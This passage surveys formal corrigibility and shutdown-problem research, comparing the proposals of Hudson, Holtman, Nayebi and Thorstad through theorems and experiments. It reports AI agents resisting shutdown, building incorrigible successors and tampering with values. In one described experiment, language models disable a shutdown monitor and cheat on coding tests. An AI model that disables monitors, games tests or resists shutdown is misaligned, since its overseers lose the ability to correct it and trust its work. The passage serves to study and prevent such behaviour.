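Hudson's Theorem 4.1 rules out what he calls goal tampering, but it doesn't prevent this sale. The theorem concerns agents that would gain from the change of goal itself, for instance because they learned to value a high score instead of good results. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so rewriting the goal comes too late to raise the score. In this sale, the Cat gives the agent cars, which the agent would value even if its goal stayed the same.

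### Successors and the criticism of Holtman

An agent might also build an incorrigible successor. Hudson deals with this by adding a penalty to the goal before transforming it. The penalty applies to every action in $A_{NRC}$, the set of actions that create agents without a recursively corrigible goal. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and also leads to corrigible successors. The penalty is larger than the range of $Q_G$, so no advantage can outweigh it. Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its successors, so a corrigible successor is no less useful to it than an incorrigible one.

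If the designers put the Cat's offer in $A_{NRC}$, the agent refuses any bribe they allowed for when they calculated the range, whereas Holtman's fixed penalty of 10,000 fails against a bribe of 5,006 cars. But the designers have to know which actions belong in the set. Hudson leaves a complete definition of the set to later work and suggests that, for now, it could include actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

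The claim about performance also changes, because Theorem 3.6 compares the new agent with one that already has the penalty. If an unstoppable machine would build one extra car, a plain $G$-agent would use it but neither of these agents would, so the theorem doesn't count the missing car as a loss.

Hudson objects that Holtman's design has problems once the world state includes the agent or the shutdown signals, and cites only the paper on the input terminal. The part about the agent is fair to that paper, since the container function is outside the state, but the part about the signals is not, because $i$ and $p$ are both in the state.

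### Tests of the transformed goal

The August 2026 version of Hudson's paper includes three experiments. In one, a simulated agent has to cross a tile that requests shutdown 90 per cent of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs when a second, unauthorised shutdown tile was active, and in 92 per cent when it was switched off. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in less than 10 per cent of runs.

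A second experiment measures the distance between agents. An agent collects fruit, and certain fruit may trigger an update. Hudson compares its policy with that of an agent trained without update signals, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability. The agent with the transformed goal had the lowest divergence. An agent simply given a large reward for updates did about as well, but it sometimes ignored nearby ripe fruit to look for an update.

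In the third experiment, three language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. They faced shutdown by a monitor if their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When the instructions described the ordinary goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal in the instructions, the figure fell to 1 per cent. The models still cheated about as often, in 92 per cent of cases compared with 87 before. As a proof by comparison would lead one to expect, the corrigible agent stops resisting shutdown but keeps the original agent's other faults.

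### Five utilities in order of priority

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi replaces the single goal with five utilities and gives the safety-related ones more weight than the task. His model is an off-switch game between an assistant and a human. The assistant sends a message and then acts without permission, waits for approval, or shuts itself off. If it waits, the human lets it act or turns it off.

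| Utility | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | $+1$ for waiting, $-1$ for acting without approval or shutting itself off |
| $U_2$, switch access | A penalty for any change in the chance that the off switch works |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | $+1$ if every message is true, $-1$ otherwise |
| $U_4$, caution | A penalty for changing how well the assistant could achieve a set of other goals |
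| $U_5$, task | Ordinary usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The assistant maximises $\sum_i\alpha_iU_i$ with decreasing weights. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain in task utility can outweigh a safety violation. For example, with $B=1$ and a caution penalty that is always 0 or −1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough.

**Theorem 1** states that every optimal assistant waits for approval, tells the truth, leaves the switch alone and avoids unnecessary side effects. Within those limits, it maximises the task utility. The proof compares two policies of the same agent. Take any policy that sometimes acts without approval or shuts itself off, and replace each such move with waiting. If the original policy makes such moves with probability $P$, the change gains at least

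$$P\,(2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5)$$

which is $P$ with the weights above. The original policy was therefore not optimal. The same method removes lies and then side effects.

The theorem also has a version for imperfect agents. If the learned utility is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ and the assistant's plan falls short of the best one by $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, the probability of a violation is at most $C(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$, where $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. In this example $C=7/3$, so if both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 0.12.

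### The guarantee over many rounds

**Theorem 3** extends the result to $T$ rounds with a discount factor $\gamma$. If $\varepsilon_\gamma=\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}/(1-\gamma)$, then

$$\Pr(\text{any violation})\le\varepsilon_\gamma\,C_\Delta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}$$

The proof replaces a bad move in round $t$ with waiting and keeps the rest of the policy unchanged. This may reduce the value of later rounds by up to $\varepsilon_0=2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. Each safety margin must exceed $\varepsilon_0$, and $C_\Delta$ is the sum of the reciprocals of the margins after subtracting $\varepsilon_0$ from each.

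One step of the proof requires counting this later loss only in the histories where the bad move occurs. This is correct because the two policies are identical until the assistant makes the bad move, which is the same reasoning behind Shoup's difference lemma.

The condition on the margins can hold only if $\gamma$ is small. Nayebi writes that suitable weights exist if $\gamma$ is below a limit that is at most one third, and that designers should otherwise clip the rewards. The following calculation, which is not in his paper, gives a stricter limit. The margin for caution is less than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$ because the first three weights are larger than the fourth. So $\alpha_4$ must exceed $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which requires $\gamma<1/9$. Such an agent gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the current one, whereas the agents in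 the car factory use $\gamma=0.9$.

Even with a suitable $\gamma$, the bound grows quickly with the number of rounds. With $\gamma=0.05$, weights of 40, 22, 21, 20 and 1, and a combined error $\varepsilon_\gamma$ of 0.001, the bound is about 0.19 for three rounds and more than 1, and so uninformative, for four. Discounting causes this growth, as in the theorem of Tětek and colleagues on approximately rational agents. If there are no errors, the probability of a violation is zero for any number of rounds, but the margins are still necessary.

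Nayebi also gives a condition under which the assistant benefits people over many rounds. It requires the expected task utility in every safe history to be at least $B$. Since task utility can't exceed $B$, the assistant must always achieve the maximum to meet this condition, and the formula then allows no error.

### When somebody tampers with the values

The theorem for many rounds assumes that the five utilities stay in place and that every sub-agent inherits them. Nayebi argues that a single reward function could not replace them. His Proposition 1 adds an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. In the car factory, where the highest reward is 20, the constant might be 41. The agent would choose that action because it would value it at 410, compared with at most 200 for making cars.

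That argument applies to hedonistic agents, as Everitt and colleagues define them, but not to Holtman's agents, which would value the action only for the cars that the changed agent would then build. The weighted sum of the five utilities is also a single number, but it avoids the problem because the off-switch game scores every round by the same five utilities.

In the February 2026 workshop version, Nayebi adds a direct incentive against tampering. $U_4$ now also rewards keeping the assistant's own values and weights unchanged. Because the task utility is bounded, the designers can make the penalty for tampering larger than any task utility the assistant could gain from it within a single round.

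$U_4$ penalises any difference from what would happen if the assistant did nothing. If the Weasel is about to scramble the assistant's values, doing nothing would let them change, so stopping the Weasel counts as a side effect. An optimal assistant would therefore let the attack happen, although the paper does not discuss this case.

For an agent whose values have already changed, Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility (Proposition 4). The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds an agent that misbehaves if the program halts and otherwise does nothing. A method that could recognise safe agents could therefore decide which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

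The same construction limits comparisons between agents. The agent in the proof and an agent that always does nothing act alike forever only if the program never halts, so no general test can establish that a changed agent will always act like an acceptable one. People can still prove that a particular agent will, as in the theorems about self-modifying agents.

Checking a limited number of steps is easier. In Proposition 5, Nayebi proposes simulating the agent many times and calling it safe if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. But he defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten is unsafe but would usually pass this test. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

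### Shutdown in specified circumstances

Thorstad requires much less than agreement with a comparison agent. In his version of the shutdown problem, he specifies a set of circumstances $C$ in which the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent the request. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, $C$ contains the situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

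This is a requirement on one agent, but it suggests a weak equivalence in which two agents are equivalent if they respond to shutdown requests the same way throughout $C$. The relation is transitive because $C$ doesn't depend on the agents. It ignores almost everything else they do. The lobbying agent in the car factory could be equivalent to an agent that never lobbies, since a few more years of petrol cars would probably not be an existential catastrophe.

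Thorstad prefers the narrower problem partly because broader solutions can reduce performance. His example is a proposal by Elliott Thornley, which Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested in 2026. Their agents have no preference between histories of different lengths, so they have no reason to delay a shutdown. The researchers compare each agent with the best policy for a history of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before shutdown, or 100 if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent that delays half the time and collects every available coin averages 50.5 coins, while one that always delays gets 100. Both receive a perfect score. Hudson adds that such agents may still resist shutdown, because they treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

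Thorstad also argues that a request can change what an agent wants to do. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, a shutdown request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. Suppose an agent values carrying on safely at 200, shutting down at 0 and a catastrophe at −10,000. If it thinks the chance of a catastrophe from carrying on is 0.001, carrying on is worth about 190. If the request raises that estimate to 0.05, carrying on is worth $0.95\times200-0.05\times10{,}000=-310$, so the agent shuts down.

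This argument depends on the agent's goals. Thorstad acknowledges that it fails for an agent that is largely unconcerned about people, and he asks those who expect such agents to defend that assumption. An agent that has lost its utility function could be such an agent. If the changed function gives a catastrophe a value of 0 instead of −10,000, carrying on is still worth 190 after the request, so the agent ignores the request. Under his requirement, this would be a failure if the agent were about to cause a catastrophe, but it would not be under a comparison that ends when the agent loses its utility function.
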